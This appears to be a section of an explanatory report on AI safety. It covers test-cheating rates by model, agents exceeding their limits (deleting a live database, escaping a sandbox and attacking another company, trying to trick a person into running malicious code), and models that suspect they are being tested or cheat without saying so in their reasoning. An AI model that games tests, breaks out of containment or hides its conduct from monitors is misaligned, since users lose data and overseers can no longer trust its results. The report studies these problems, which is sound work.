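| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
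| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Each result averages only 25 scenarios, so small differences mean little. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

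In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than others. The institute concludes that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its model, so companies can probably do a lot to reduce it. It adds that cheating may not be easy to train away, since people had reported it in leading models more than a year earlier.

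Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested this with 22 models on another set of cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but they made four of the models cheat more. Cheating also made the models look more capable than they were. Without special instructions, they passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly.

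### Agents that exceed their limits

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it not to change anything. A year later, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the closed system meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

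*UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents from both companies also took unauthorised actions in British testing, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code. In another test, which a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model tried to get into the testing institute's own systems from outside and set off an alarm.

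Anthropic has since reported a large improvement. It tested its models in a closed system that it had deliberately made easy to escape. Claude Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the system in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026).

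But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a separate British test, an early version considered in 96% of cases that someone might be testing its behaviour, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

Low rates of overstepping in tests are weaker evidence when the model may have detected the test. Suppose a model oversteps its limits in 2% of cases when it suspects a test and in 30% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the measured rate will be about 3% (0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 30%), but the rate in ordinary use could be ten times as high. These results don't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, and considering that something may be a test isn't the same as believing it.

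### How far the three problems have got

The path from a warning to a lasting result has eight steps, and all three problems seem to have stalled around the same point.

| Step | Invented facts | Cheating | Exceeding limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attention | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Money | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Working technique | Partly | Partly | Partly |
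| Adoption | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Measured fall in harm | No | No | No |
| Lasting fall | No | No | No |

The last two rows are unfavorable despite the improvements in tests because a lower rate of cheating doesn't reduce the total if people use AI much more. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. If users gave the newer model five times as many tasks, it would cheat about 45% more often in total, with about 20 cases in 500 tasks compared with 14 in 100 for the older model.

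Nobody has a good count of the actual harm from AI misbehavior. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving and rates 121 of them as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, an AI system sorted them, and it isn't clear how many tasks went well for each one that went wrong. A rate, like airline deaths per boarding, would be far more useful.

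### How much effort goes into safety

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of AI research papers from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety, although the number of safety papers was growing quickly. Papers are a poor measure of effort, since companies do much of their work without publishing it. Companies also don't usually disclose how much they spend on safety, so nobody can check whether total spending is close to the 1% of GDP that Jones recommends for the United States.

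Promises of resources are not always reliable. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and people familiar with the team told *Fortune* that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

Complexity limits companies' safety work, as does money. Shah told 80,000 Hours that companies care about safety but can make only a few changes for it at a time. A new model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, and a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly make it slower or worse at following instructions. He advises outsiders to treat the companies as apathetic and bring them precise proposals that won't interfere with anything else. His team can recommend against releasing a model, but Google's chief executive can overrule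 it.

### Rules and deadlines

On 29 September 2026 several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Outside auditors could help substantially if the companies give them enough access, but companies can usually withdraw from a voluntary agreement.

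The European Union has binding rules on AI but has delayed some of them. Its AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027. In July 2026 an amendment postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. One reason was that companies didn't yet have the technical standards they needed to comply.

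The delay doesn't cover the Act's rules for general-purpose models such as Claude and Gemini. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to unilaterally pause. It argued that if it stopped while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. Gan's model partly supports this argument, because a company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that applied to every company would.

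Another defence, from Shah, is that companies shouldn't bind themselves to particular safety measures, because researchers keep changing their minds about which are best. A few years ago, for example, many wanted to train AI on more AI safety papers, but now many would rather remove them from the training data, partly because a badly behaved model could learn from them how to avoid its safeguards. Shah also says promises don't work, since a company can always withdraw them. He finds Google's statements easier to trust because the company is so cautious about what it promises, though he works there and isn't a neutral judge.

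His argument works better for technical details than for a promise to pause. People may change their minds about what to put in the training data, but they are less likely to decide that a company should go ahead when its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic's own reason is stronger, but it is a reason for governments to impose the same rule on every company. Shah would rather have expert auditors check what companies do, much as central banks supervise commercial banks.

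### Evidence about future systems

Shah says good behaviour by today's models "isn't really that much evidence" about the problems that first worried him, such as supervising an AI whose arguments people struggle to follow. AI may also become powerful enough at some point to take control, and a system that knew this could behave well until it was sure of succeeding. Researchers would then need methods they had developed on weaker systems to work the first time on a stronger one.

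The record so far is better evidence of how companies behave than of how well their methods work. Companies reduce faults that their customers notice, though at very different speeds. They would have less reason to fix a fault that no customer could see, and it would probably be harder to fix.

Researchers may also find it harder to see what future models are doing. They can now read much of the reasoning a model writes down as it works, and Shah's best guess was that this would remain useful for another four or five years. But AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. When testers asked about the cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time. The institute can still catch most cheating by other means, but it warns that these may work less well on more capable models.

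Some test results may not apply even to the same models in a different setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. On a new problem with no examples to copy, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. Gray Swan's cheating rates may therefore underestimate how often agents cheat at companies that run them in large teams.
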